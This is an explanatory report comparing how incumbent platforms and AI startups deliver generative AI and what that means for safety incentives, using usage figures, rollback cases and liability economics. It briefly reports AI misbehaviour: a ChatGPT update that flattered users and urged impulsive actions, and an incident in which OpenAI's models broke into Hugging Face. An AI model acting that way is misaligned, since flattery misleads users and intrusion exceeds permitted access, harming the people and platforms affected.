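# Does AI spreading through incumbent platforms rather than startups change safety practice?

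## How AI products reach people, and four safety questions that follow

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Many people encounter it in a product they already used, such as a search engine, a messaging app or an office suite. Others download an app from a startup, or go straight to ChatGPT or Claude, the chatbots of OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI companies that were startups not long ago. The same model can produce the answer in each case, but the companies offering it to users differ in how many people they serve, how much money they have and whom they depend on. They may also differ in their safety practice, which means testing a product, noticing the harm it does, correcting that harm and paying for it.

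A large company has more reason than a startup to follow good safety practice, because it has more reputation and assets to lose and more regulators and journalists watching it. But its mistakes can also reach more people, since a fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users can affect all of them. And if the company builds, tests and distributes its own AI, it can keep what it learns about its faults to itself.

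### From a trained model to an answer on a phone

A model is the trained part of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a system, the finished product that people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. The distinction matters for safety because a filter that blocks harmful answers may be part of the system. If so, another company that rents the same model has to supply its own filter.

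Suppose two friends are chatting on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, and one types "@Meta AI" and asks which of two painkillers is safer with alcohol. Their other messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only their own devices can read them. The digital-rights group EFF points out that the question to the assistant is not encrypted this way, and Meta may use it for training. The question goes to Meta's servers, where a model produces a reply that both friends see in the chat. When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, described the service in *Meta AI*, the model was Llama 3, which Meta had trained itself. The assistant appears in Meta's apps automatically, and the regulator says people can mute it but cannot turn it off.

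Meta fills three roles here. It is the *model provider*, the company that trains and supplies a model. It is also the *deployer*, the company or institution that puts a model into a product or service people use. Finally, it is the *distributor*, the company whose app store, marketplace, cloud or operating system carries a deployer's product to users, as WhatsApp does for the assistants inside it.

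A small company's product takes a longer route. A firm of five people might make an app that helps students revise. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the firm rents one. A student's question goes to the firm's server, which adds instructions on how a tutor should behave and sends everything to a model provider through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model may run on a third company's machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company serves Claude both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The student gets the app itself from Apple's or Google's store.

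Four companies have now helped produce one answer. Each sees a different part of the chain, and none controls all of it. The model provider knows how it trained the model but little about the students. The five-person firm knows its customers but cannot inspect the training. The app store can examine the app but cannot see the conversations. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users best understand what they will do with an answer but may not know about failure modes that someone further up the chain has already identified.

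The EU's AI Act divides these roles differently. It distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers of those systems (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Under the Act, the five-person firm would be a system provider and a school that used its app would be a deployer. The broader sense of "deployer" given above covers both.

### Incumbents, entrants and the companies in between

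An *incumbent platform* is a company that had a dominant product and a large user base before it added generative AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon are the main examples. An *entrant* is a small or young company, or a lone developer, that launches an AI product without an existing user base.

Entrants compete with incumbents but also depend on them for models and distribution. An application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another, a point that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) connects to market concentration. Depending on a distributor can be even worse. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the EU's competition chief said that WhatsApp users could talk to ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity, and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke until January 2026, when Meta shut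 out every assistant except its own (Ribera, 2026).

Meta did this by changing the terms of the interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. It introduced the new policy on 15 October 2025 and readmitted rivals for a fee on 4 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission regarded the fee as a ban in practice. On 9 June, it gave Meta five working days to restore free access while the antitrust investigation continued. In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, as summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

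The order is provisional and concerns competition, so it is not evidence of whether any of these assistants was safe. But it does show how much power a distributor has, since a change of terms removed rivals regardless of how careful they were. A distributor could use the same power to quickly remove a dangerous product.

The dispute also shows why two categories are too few. A *new large AI developer* is a company that began as an AI startup and now has a mass market of its own, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission justified its order partly by the need to let smaller players and new entrants challenge large incumbents, and ChatGPT was among the assistants that regained free access. Meta replied that the Commission had given a paid product away to OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world", as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU orders Meta to restore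 WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Both sides had a point, because OpenAI was seeking renewed access to WhatsApp but is itself the supplier in much of the rest of the industry.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI as an example of a company that is at once a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. OpenAI's models reach Microsoft, IBM and, through a licence for Microsoft's cloud, TikTok's owner ByteDance. Capital and computing power flow the other way. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies appear together in the data in all 48 months, and Anthropic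 and Google in 44. These figures count reported ties but don't measure their size, and because the search started from 36 large model providers, it covers this part of the industry best.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore resemble incumbents in reach and resources, but they resemble entrants in that they had no older mass-market product to protect and rely on other companies' clouds. A study comparing "big tech" with "startups" could get a different result depending on which group it puts them in. Their classification also depends on the date, since OpenAI did not yet have a mass market when it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

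### Noticing harm and paying for it

*Incident visibility* is the chance that someone outside the company notices a harmful event, records it and traces it to its cause. In a single case, one can ask who discovered the problem and whether it came to light through a user's complaint, a journalist's test, a court filing or the company's own announcement.

Apple's news summaries are an easy case because the BBC, the injured party, could see the errors on a screen and could easily publicise them. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that the BBC complained in December 2024 about a feature that condensed iPhone notifications and had put false headlines beside the BBC's logo. One headline said that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the murder of a health-insurance executive, had shot himself.

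In August 2025, users of Claude began to report worse answers, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. An investigation that began in late August found three separate bugs. Users had noticed the harm, but only the company could trace its cause, so any record of visibility needs separate entries for who can notice a fault and who can trace it.

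A lack of reported incidents may mean that a product is safe, that it has few users, or that outsiders can't see its problems. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. Press coverage is a poor substitute because the number of articles partly reflects how famous the company is. In the data of Cen and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the ties recorded in a given month appear in a single document, while the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, appears in 35 documents from 18 publishers.

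A study of liability would record whom the injured people sued, how the case ended and whether the defendant could pay. A *judgment-proof firm* has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it. If the five-person firm owns $200,000 and its app contributes to an injury worth $10 million, a court can take only the $200,000, and the other $9.8 million gives the owners no financial reason to be careful.

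The injured person will then look for a richer company in the chain to sue. It is often unclear whether the law allows this, because a harm can be difficult to trace to one design choice and several companies share responsibility for the product. European law has begun to settle some of these questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to makers of defective components and software. The injured person could therefore have a claim against the model provider. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which moves responsibility down the chain.

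Lawsuits are a biased sample of harms. Claimants and their lawyers have good reason to sue whoever can pay, so large companies will be over-represented among defendants even if their products are no worse.

### Taking a faulty product back

*Rollback* means withdrawing or reversing an AI feature or model after release. It is measured in days from launch, or from the first public report of a fault, to withdrawal. Counting from launch includes the time before anyone notices a fault, which can be months even if withdrawal follows within a day of the first complaint.

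Because a chatbot like ChatGPT runs on its company's servers, users get a new version without doing anything when the company replaces the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

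OpenAI fully withdrew the release roughly five days after it began, which is fast. The central control that made this possible had also spread the mistake to ChatGPT's users in two days. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its test scores and a trial with a small number of users looked good. A company that can roll back a release quickly may still check it poorly beforehand, and may even be tempted to check less because rollback is quick.

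When software runs on the user's own phone, toy or car, each device has to install an update before a change takes effect. Apple's summaries seem to have worked this way. The software developer Willison (2024) understood that a small Apple model generated them on the phone itself. He wrote about the false headlines on 14 December 2024 and added on 16 January 2025, 33 days later, that Apple planned to disable the summaries for news. The suspension came with the iOS 18.3 software update, according to T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended*, so a phone whose owner put off the update presumably went on summarising news. The need for an update explains only part of the delay, because Apple also had to decide to act, and a company can take a month over that decision even when everything runs on its servers.

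A server-side repair does not always reach everyone at once, either. A small firm that rents Claude through Amazon, for example, has to wait for both companies. One of the three bugs in Claude, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days later, on 4 September, and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, 42 days after the bug began. On Amazon's cloud the work was still under way when Anthropic published its account. Exposure varied even more. At the worst hour the bug affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, while misrouted traffic on Amazon's cloud peaked at 0.18 per cent.

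For an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can stop offering the file but cannot recall the copies.

### Counting the checkers

Concentration of oversight depends on how many independent bodies check a product. The fewer there are, the more each one matters. These bodies can include regulators, outside auditors, researchers with access, app-store reviewers and a model provider that enforces its terms of use. The company's own safety team does not count because it is not independent.

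A fair count includes only bodies that actually inspected the product, since a body that can cut a product off doesn't necessarily inspect it. Counting every body with that power can make the five-person firm look better supervised than Meta. The firm must accept terms from its model provider, cloud company and app store, any of which could cut it off, while Meta AI reaches WhatsApp users without needing another company's model or another messaging service's consent.

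Different products can also depend on the same safety check. If a thousand small apps use one model, the provider's tests may be the only serious check on that model. A fault those tests miss can then appear in all thousand apps at once, which is called a *correlated failure*. Bengio and colleagues say that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, and that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

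Cen and colleagues quantify the dependence with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the companies' squared shares, H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where each share is a company's fraction of all recorded relationships. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score. For relationships that concern AI models, it is about 28, in a network of 1,204 companies. Cen and colleagues expect weighting the companies by revenue to show even more concentration.

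## Who delivers AI to users: the figures on incumbents and startups

Many people expect advanced AI to spread mainly through companies that are already dominant, because those companies already have the users. The figures support this if we count everyone AI reaches, since more Americans read AI summaries in their search results than use a chatbot. But the chatbot they use most is ChatGPT, and by one estimate businesses spend more on AI applications from startups than on those from established software companies.

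### Reading a search summary and opening a chatbot

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. Sixty per cent said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. About half said they used chatbots, and about a quarter used one daily. Google and Microsoft run the search engines that most Americans use, so counting people who read these summaries as AI users favours incumbents.

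Another 10 per cent were not sure whether they had read an AI summary. People who never asked for AI may not realise they are using it, and someone misled by a summary might blame the website it cites. AI incidents could therefore be harder to recognise when the AI is part of a familiar product, even when users see the error.

The order changes when people are asked which chatbots they use. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 per cent of American adults say they use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Google's Gemini, 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot and 14 per cent Meta AI. Another 6 per cent use Claude, and 3 per cent use Character.ai, a startup's app for talking to invented characters. These groups overlap, and the figures include occasional and heavy users alike.

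Use of incumbents' assistants also varies less with age. Sixty-one per cent of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 65 and over. For Meta AI the figures are 14 and 10 per cent. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), an academic survey of six countries, found the same pattern. It attributes the minimal age differences for Copilot and Meta AI to their place inside widely used products. Incumbents may therefore be bringing AI to older people who would not have looked for it.

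### A billion users, depending on who counts

Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation, also has more than a billion, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

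Meta told investors in October 2025 that more than a billion people a month used Meta AI (TipRanks, *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*). On the same call, Meta (2025) said that 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day, so evidently not everyone who is offered the assistant uses it.

OpenAI reports weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. Its last disclosed figure was 900 million in February 2026, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* (2026).

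Outside estimates put ChatGPT well ahead, though its lead is shrinking. Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app and web use, found that ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell below 50 per cent for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent (1.1 billion users), Gemini 27.7 per cent (662 million) and Claude 10.3 per cent (245 million), according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

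Each of those pairs of numbers implies a total of about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to add up every assistant's users, counting a person twice if they use two assistants. By this method, ChatGPT loses share whenever one of its users also tries Gemini, even if that person keeps using ChatGPT. ChatGPT's mobile app first reached a billion monthly users in May, two months after ChatGPT's share fell below half.

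Sensor Tower's figures also differ from the companies' own. It put Gemini at 662 million users at the end of May, but Google reported 950 million in July. The gap is far wider for Meta AI. Tech Digest puts Meta AI below 5 per cent on Sensor Tower's measure, or fewer than about 120 million people, while Meta claims over a billion. Sensor Tower measures use of apps and websites, but much of Meta AI's use is inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where it would be hard for an outside tracker to separate from ordinary messaging. That probably explains most of the difference. If so, independent data are weakest for AI inside existing products, and the only available count comes from the company that benefits from a high number.

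Other trackers disagree about the size of ChatGPT's lead but agree that it is falling:

- Apptopia, which measures mobile apps, had ChatGPT's share dropping from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in early 2026, as Nolan reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026).
- Comscore, an audience-measurement company, estimated ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven assistants. Rijo reports that it went from 70 per cent in January 2026 to 50 per cent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30. Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error.
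- On US desktop computers in March, Comscore (2026) counted 33.9 million visitors to ChatGPT, 10.7 million to Gemini and 5 million to Copilot. ChatGPT had about 62 per cent of the visitors to the seven services listed.

ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it, averaging about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). If those averages hold for all the users in Sensor Tower's estimates, people spend about three and a half times as long with ChatGPT as with Gemini, although ChatGPT has only 1.7 times as many users. Which measure matters depends on the harm. The number of people who see a false statement matters when it appears in a single answer, but hours of use are a better guide to emotional dependence, which can build up over many conversations. One in ten adults in the Pew survey used chatbots for emotional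 support.

Huang attributes part of Gemini's growth to Google's Android phone software and its other services. Claude had no such help and still grew from 4.4 to nearly 14 per cent of US users in the year to May 2026. In March, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, people uninstalled ChatGPT at up to three times the usual rate, and many appeared to switch to Claude. People who dislike a company's conduct can easily delete its app, but they cannot remove Meta AI from WhatsApp without giving up WhatsApp, which may weaken one of the pressures on an incumbent to behave well.

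### Where businesses spend their money

Companies spent about $19 billion on generative AI applications in 2025, and startups took 63 per cent of it, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. These estimates come from *2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual reports by Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm. The report appeared on 9 December 2025, so its figures are a year old, and the market had more than tripled in the twelve months before publication.

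Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Menlo then combined their answers with a market model, in which it labelled each supplier a startup or an incumbent and estimated the supplier's revenue from public information and press reports. The 63 per cent figure therefore depends partly on estimates of what private companies earn.

Menlo also profits when startups do well. It has invested in Anthropic and in several of the application companies it praises in the report, and it marks these investments with asterisks. The disclosure is helpful, but Menlo's definition of the market still needs checking.

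Menlo left out AI features built into existing software, such as the assistant in Intuit's accounting products. This strongly favours startups in the estimates, because incumbents deliver much of their AI this way, often without a separate price. The estimates include Microsoft Copilot, but an AI feature that comes free with an office subscription may generate no revenue to count, however many employees use it.

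Menlo's two labels also leave no separate category for new large AI developers. Menlo names ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot as the leading general-purpose assistants for business, a category worth $7.2 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic received half of that money and Menlo labelled both companies startups, they would account for $3.6 billion of the roughly $12 billion that makes up startups' 63 per cent share. The other startups would have $8.4 billion, or 44 per cent of the market.

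The half is only an illustration, but AI startup revenue is concentrated. The Information, a technology news outlet, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic take 89 per cent of it. That figure can't be combined with Menlo's because they cover different pools of money, but it does mean that most of the growth in "startup revenue" could come from two companies with hundreds of millions of users between them. In that case, we could learn little about small firms from that growth.

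Startups do less well further from the user. Incumbents hold 56 per cent of what Menlo calls infrastructure, the data and monitoring tools that companies use to build AI products. That figure excludes payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for running models on their clouds, so it probably understates the incumbents' share. Menlo puts Anthropic's share of business spending on rented models at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. A company that buys an application from a small startup will usually also rely on one of these three.

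In Menlo's breakdown by department, startups have 91 per cent of the small market for AI in finance and operations. Menlo says demands for accuracy slow down incumbents such as Intuit. If that is right, startups are ahead partly because they release products that a more cautious company would hold back. Menlo considers this an advantage and gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the startups' products make more mistakes or the incumbents are just slow.

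The Pew and Reuters Institute surveys are good substitutes for commercial estimates of AI use, but they don't cover who earns the revenue. Estimates by investors and journalists are still the main evidence on revenue.

### Tools that employers assign and tools that workers choose

Incumbents have an advantage at work, where the employer often picks the software and already buys its email and document tools from Microsoft or Google. *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* (Webster, 2026) describes a survey by PYMNTS, a trade publisher, in which Copilot ranked first at work but the ranking changed completely when workers could choose for themselves.

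The same survey suggests that an employer's choice of AI tool also affects what employees use in their private lives. Of the people whose employer gave them an AI tool, 78 per cent also used it for personal tasks, and 44 per cent did so after hours. The survey also found that 53 per cent of employed Americans used AI for their jobs. Pew found 38 per cent, but Pew asked only about chatbots, and a few months earlier.

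Licence counts are a poor measure of preference or use. Google sold more than eight million seats of Gemini Enterprise in the product's first four months, according to its *Q4 earnings call*. A seat is a licence for one employee, and it counts as sold even if that employee never opens the program.

Employees bring many AI tools into companies without the employer buying them. Menlo estimates that 27 per cent of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary software. The share may be close to 40 per cent if it includes staff who pay for tools like ChatGPT with their own cards. An employer that buys licences can question the supplier about security and set rules for confidential data, but it may not know about tools that employees adopt on their own.

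### Why incumbents should win, and why they lost ground in coding

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj explain why incumbents might dominate AI even if others invent it. They ask whether a company can stop rivals from copying its innovation, and who controls *complementary assets*, the other things needed to turn an invention into a successful product. In AI, these include computing power, data and access to customers. If an invention is easy to copy and the complementary assets are scarce, most of the profit goes to whoever owns those assets.

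The reasoning goes back to the economist David Teece, who used the CT scanner as an example in 1986. The British company EMI invented it but lost the market to competitors such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment in hospitals. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect something similar in AI, with incumbents rationing access to what newcomers need and leaving them in subordinate roles in a concentrated market.

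Several of the figures fit this prediction. Gemini grew with the help of Android, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on incumbents' clouds. But the two companies' own mass markets fit it less well, and the figures for coding tools seem to contradict it directly.

Microsoft owned GitHub, where many programmers store their code, and made one of the most popular code editors. Its assistant, GitHub Copilot, was first to market. Yet the startup behind Cursor, a rival AI code editor, took a significant share of that market. Menlo says Cursor could take a whole project into account and edit several files at once before Copilot could. Cursor also offered new models from different companies as they came out, while Copilot depended on Microsoft's choice of partners. Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before its maker hired any salespeople for large companies. Across all software and product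 development, Menlo puts startups' share of the market at 71 per cent.

Microsoft's assets protected it less than they might have because it did not fully control them. It had published its editor's underlying code under an open licence, and Cursor's makers built their product on that code. Programmers could also install Cursor themselves and keep their code on GitHub. The theory concerns assets that an incumbent can withhold, so this case does not refute it, but it gives less reason to expect incumbents to win where customers can switch easily.

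The coding startups still depend on someone else's asset, the model. Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 54 per cent of the market for models used in coding and OpenAI has 21 per cent. Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it competes with companies that rent its models. Cursor's maker has some protection because it built an internal model on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Startups without an alternative could be subordinate, as the economists predicted, but to a large new AI developer instead of an old incumbent.

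### Competition decisions that could change the route

Courts and regulators can take away some of an incumbent's control over these assets. In September 2025 the US judge Amit Mehta, ruling on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search, barred the company from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser or the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. But Google kept Chrome and can still pay phone makers to feature its products. A phone maker can install ChatGPT beside Gemini, although Google may be able to pay more for the best position.

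The European Commission's order on WhatsApp affects distribution more directly, because it lets rival assistants reach users inside Meta's app. If the access lasts, more people may reach a startup's AI through an incumbent platform. Meta would then distribute assistants that it neither built nor tested. Estimates based on visits to ChatGPT's app and website would miss these users, as they appear to miss most Meta AI users.

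| Measure | Figures | Company type favoured |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 60% of US adults read AI search summaries; about half use any chatbot (Gottfried and colleagues) | Incumbent platforms |
| Companies' own user counts | Gemini app and AI Mode each over 1bn a month; Meta AI over 1bn a month; ChatGPT 900m a week (Rijo, Google, TipRanks, Tech Digest) | Incumbent platforms, though ChatGPT's weekly count is not directly comparable |
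| Chatbots people say they use | ChatGPT 44% of US adults, Gemini 24%, Copilot 17%, Meta AI 14% (Pew Research Center) | New large AI developers, because of ChatGPT |
| Share of assistant users, outside estimate | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% (Tech Newsday) | New large AI developers, with Google gaining |
| Time per user each month | ChatGPT 215 minutes, Claude 120, Gemini 100 (Huang) | New large AI developers |
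| Revenue from business AI applications | Startups 63%, incumbents 37% (Menlo Ventures) | Entrants and new large AI developers, counted together |
| Revenue of AI startups | OpenAI and Anthropic 89% (The Information) | New large AI developers |
| Business AI infrastructure | Incumbents 56% (Menlo Ventures) | Incumbent platforms |
| Tools assigned by employers | Copilot first, until workers can choose (Webster) | Incumbent platforms |
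| Spending that starts with individual workers | 27% for AI applications, 7% for ordinary software (Menlo Ventures) | Entrants and new large AI developers |

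## What economic theory predicts about company size and safety

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether large or small companies have more reason to be careful when running chemical plants and oil wells. A few recent papers extend this research to AI. The older theory predicts that companies will be more careful if they can afford to pay for the harm they do, provided someone notices the harm and traces it to them. The newer work also covers competition, shared suppliers and faults that appear in many products at once.

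### Why a firm that cannot pay takes less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a firm that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Let x be the cost of that care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the harm an accident does and A the firm's assets. Under strict liability the firm must pay for any accident it causes, but only up to what it owns. A firm that cares only about its average costs therefore chooses x to minimise

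x + p(x) × min(A, L),

where min(A, L) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. For society as a whole, the best choice minimises x + p(x) × L. The two are the same only if the firm can pay in full.

Suppose L is $100 million and p(x) = 1/(1 + x), with x and A also in millions of dollars. An accident is then certain if the firm spends nothing on care, while spending $1 million halves the risk and spending $9 million cuts it to one in ten. The firm gains from spending more on care as long as each extra dollar reduces its expected payments by more than a dollar. Those payments fall at the rate A/(1 + x)², so a firm with assets between $1 million and $100 million stops where this rate equals 1, at x = √A − 1.

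| Assets | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost the firm expects | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| 25 | 4 | 20% | 9 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 51 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

The firm with assets of 4 has an expected loss of only 3, while its victims have an expected loss of 48. The firm also has too much incentive to enter the market. It would launch a product that earned it 5, although the total costs would be 19 even with the ideal amount of care.

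Assets above 100 make no difference in this example. A company worth a trillion dollars spends 9, the same as a company that can barely cover the harm. So the model predicts a gap in safety spending between firms that can pay for the harm and firms that can't, but gives no reason to expect Google to be more careful than a financially sound medium-sized company.

The gap is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less care than it should have. If courts set the required level at 9, a firm that spends 9 owes nothing. Spending 9 is cheaper than carelessness for any firm with assets above 25, so firms that could pay only a quarter of the harm would take full care. The firm with assets of 4 would still spend 1. Courts may not know what level of care to require for a new kind of AI product.

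Firms with more assets tend to take more care, but not always. Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's assets. If care costs money, each dollar spent on it is a dollar a court can no longer take, so the firm with assets of 4 spends about 1.24 instead of 1. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Randolph Beard (1990) found that care also need not rise steadily with assets when the size of the harm is uncertain.

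A rich company can also avoid paying for harm because nobody connects it to the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists should separate this problem from insolvency, since earlier work used one name for both. In the example, if an injured person has a chance q of holding the firm responsible, a firm with assets A spends √(qA) − 1 on care. A firm with assets of 100 and a 4 per cent chance of being held responsible therefore spends 1, the same as a firm with assets of 4 that is certain to be held responsible. Large assets encourage care only if outsiders can see what went wrong, so a platform that withholds its incident data weakens its own incentive to take care.

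### Whether risky work moves to small firms

If the theory is right, a wealthy company can save money by leaving its most dangerous work to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in American industry by studying hazards that cause disease long after exposure. The delay gives companies time to arrange their affairs so that claimants can collect little. Using data on small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

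In a well-known example from the same period, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 and never paid, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

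Alberini and Austin tested the idea on toxic spills between 1987 and 1995, when the number of US states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability made spills less serious, but the effect appeared only when they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that companies were passing riskier processes to small firms. In their earlier study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, small firms in strict-liability states caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but not of halogenated solvents. According to the abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialised in riskier work without becoming more numerous. This supports Ringleb and Wiggins's claim that small firms take on the dangerous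 work, but not their claim that new firms form to do it.

Texas provides a cleaner test because a rule changed on a known date. From 2001, oil and gas drillers there had to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), large drillers broke water-protection rules about as often as before, while violations by small drillers fell noticeably. The small drillers with the worst records left the market. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Shavell's model predicts both responses, because firms that have to cover the full harm take more care and some no longer find the business worthwhile.

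More recently, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that US wells bringing in little revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenues. The wells keep producing similar amounts, but the new owners are less likely to plug them (seal them so that they don't leak).

Large companies can also use subsidiaries to limit their liability. After a US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent, mainly because they invested less in pollution control (Akey and Appel, *The Limits of Limited Liability*, 2021). The incentive to take care depends on the assets a claimant can reach, which for a subsidiary may be far less than the parent owns.

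The AI equivalent would be a large model provider that keeps its own chatbot cautious and rents the same model to small companies for riskier uses. None of these studies shows that this happens. Building an app takes less capital than drilling an oil well, so more small firms may be willing to take the risk. But an AI provider keeps more control than the seller of a well because it can cut off a customer's access to the model. Shavell suggests extending liability to a party that has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A model provider usually has the assets, and its control depends on how closely it monitors its customers.

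### Competing deployers and the company that supplies them

The firm in Shavell's model has no rivals and no supplier. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies several competing deployers that rent an AI model from one provider. The deployers might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for training. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add and competes for customers.

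A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the deployer's own safety data and n is the provider's. The parameter b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β sets how quickly they fall as data accumulates. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a particular task than the deployer's own. If ρ is 0.5, 100 examples from the provider reduce accident costs as much as 10 that the deployer collects itself.

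Each deployer aims for a total of (βbS/λ)^(1/(1+β)) examples, where λ is the price of one example and S measures how much the deployer's profit falls when its costs rise. It pays only for the examples the provider has not already supplied. When the provider does more safety work, deployers can therefore do less, but the total never falls.

Competition raises S above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from other agencies, but much of that gain cancels out across the industry, so each deployer invests more in safety than would maximise combined profit. With m deployers whose products are similar to degree γ (0 for unrelated products, 1 for identical ones), S is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the joint-profit-maximising level. For five deployers with γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.33, and if β is 1, each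 aims for 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise combined profit.

This benchmark counts only industry profit, so the result does not show that competition makes products very safe. Tsoy also calculates what would be best for firms and customers together, and the five deployers in the example invest slightly less than that. This second benchmark leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers, although an appendix adds it. More rivals also reduce each firm's profit. In the example, going from two deployers to five cuts each one's target by about 17 per cent, unless the provider makes up the difference.

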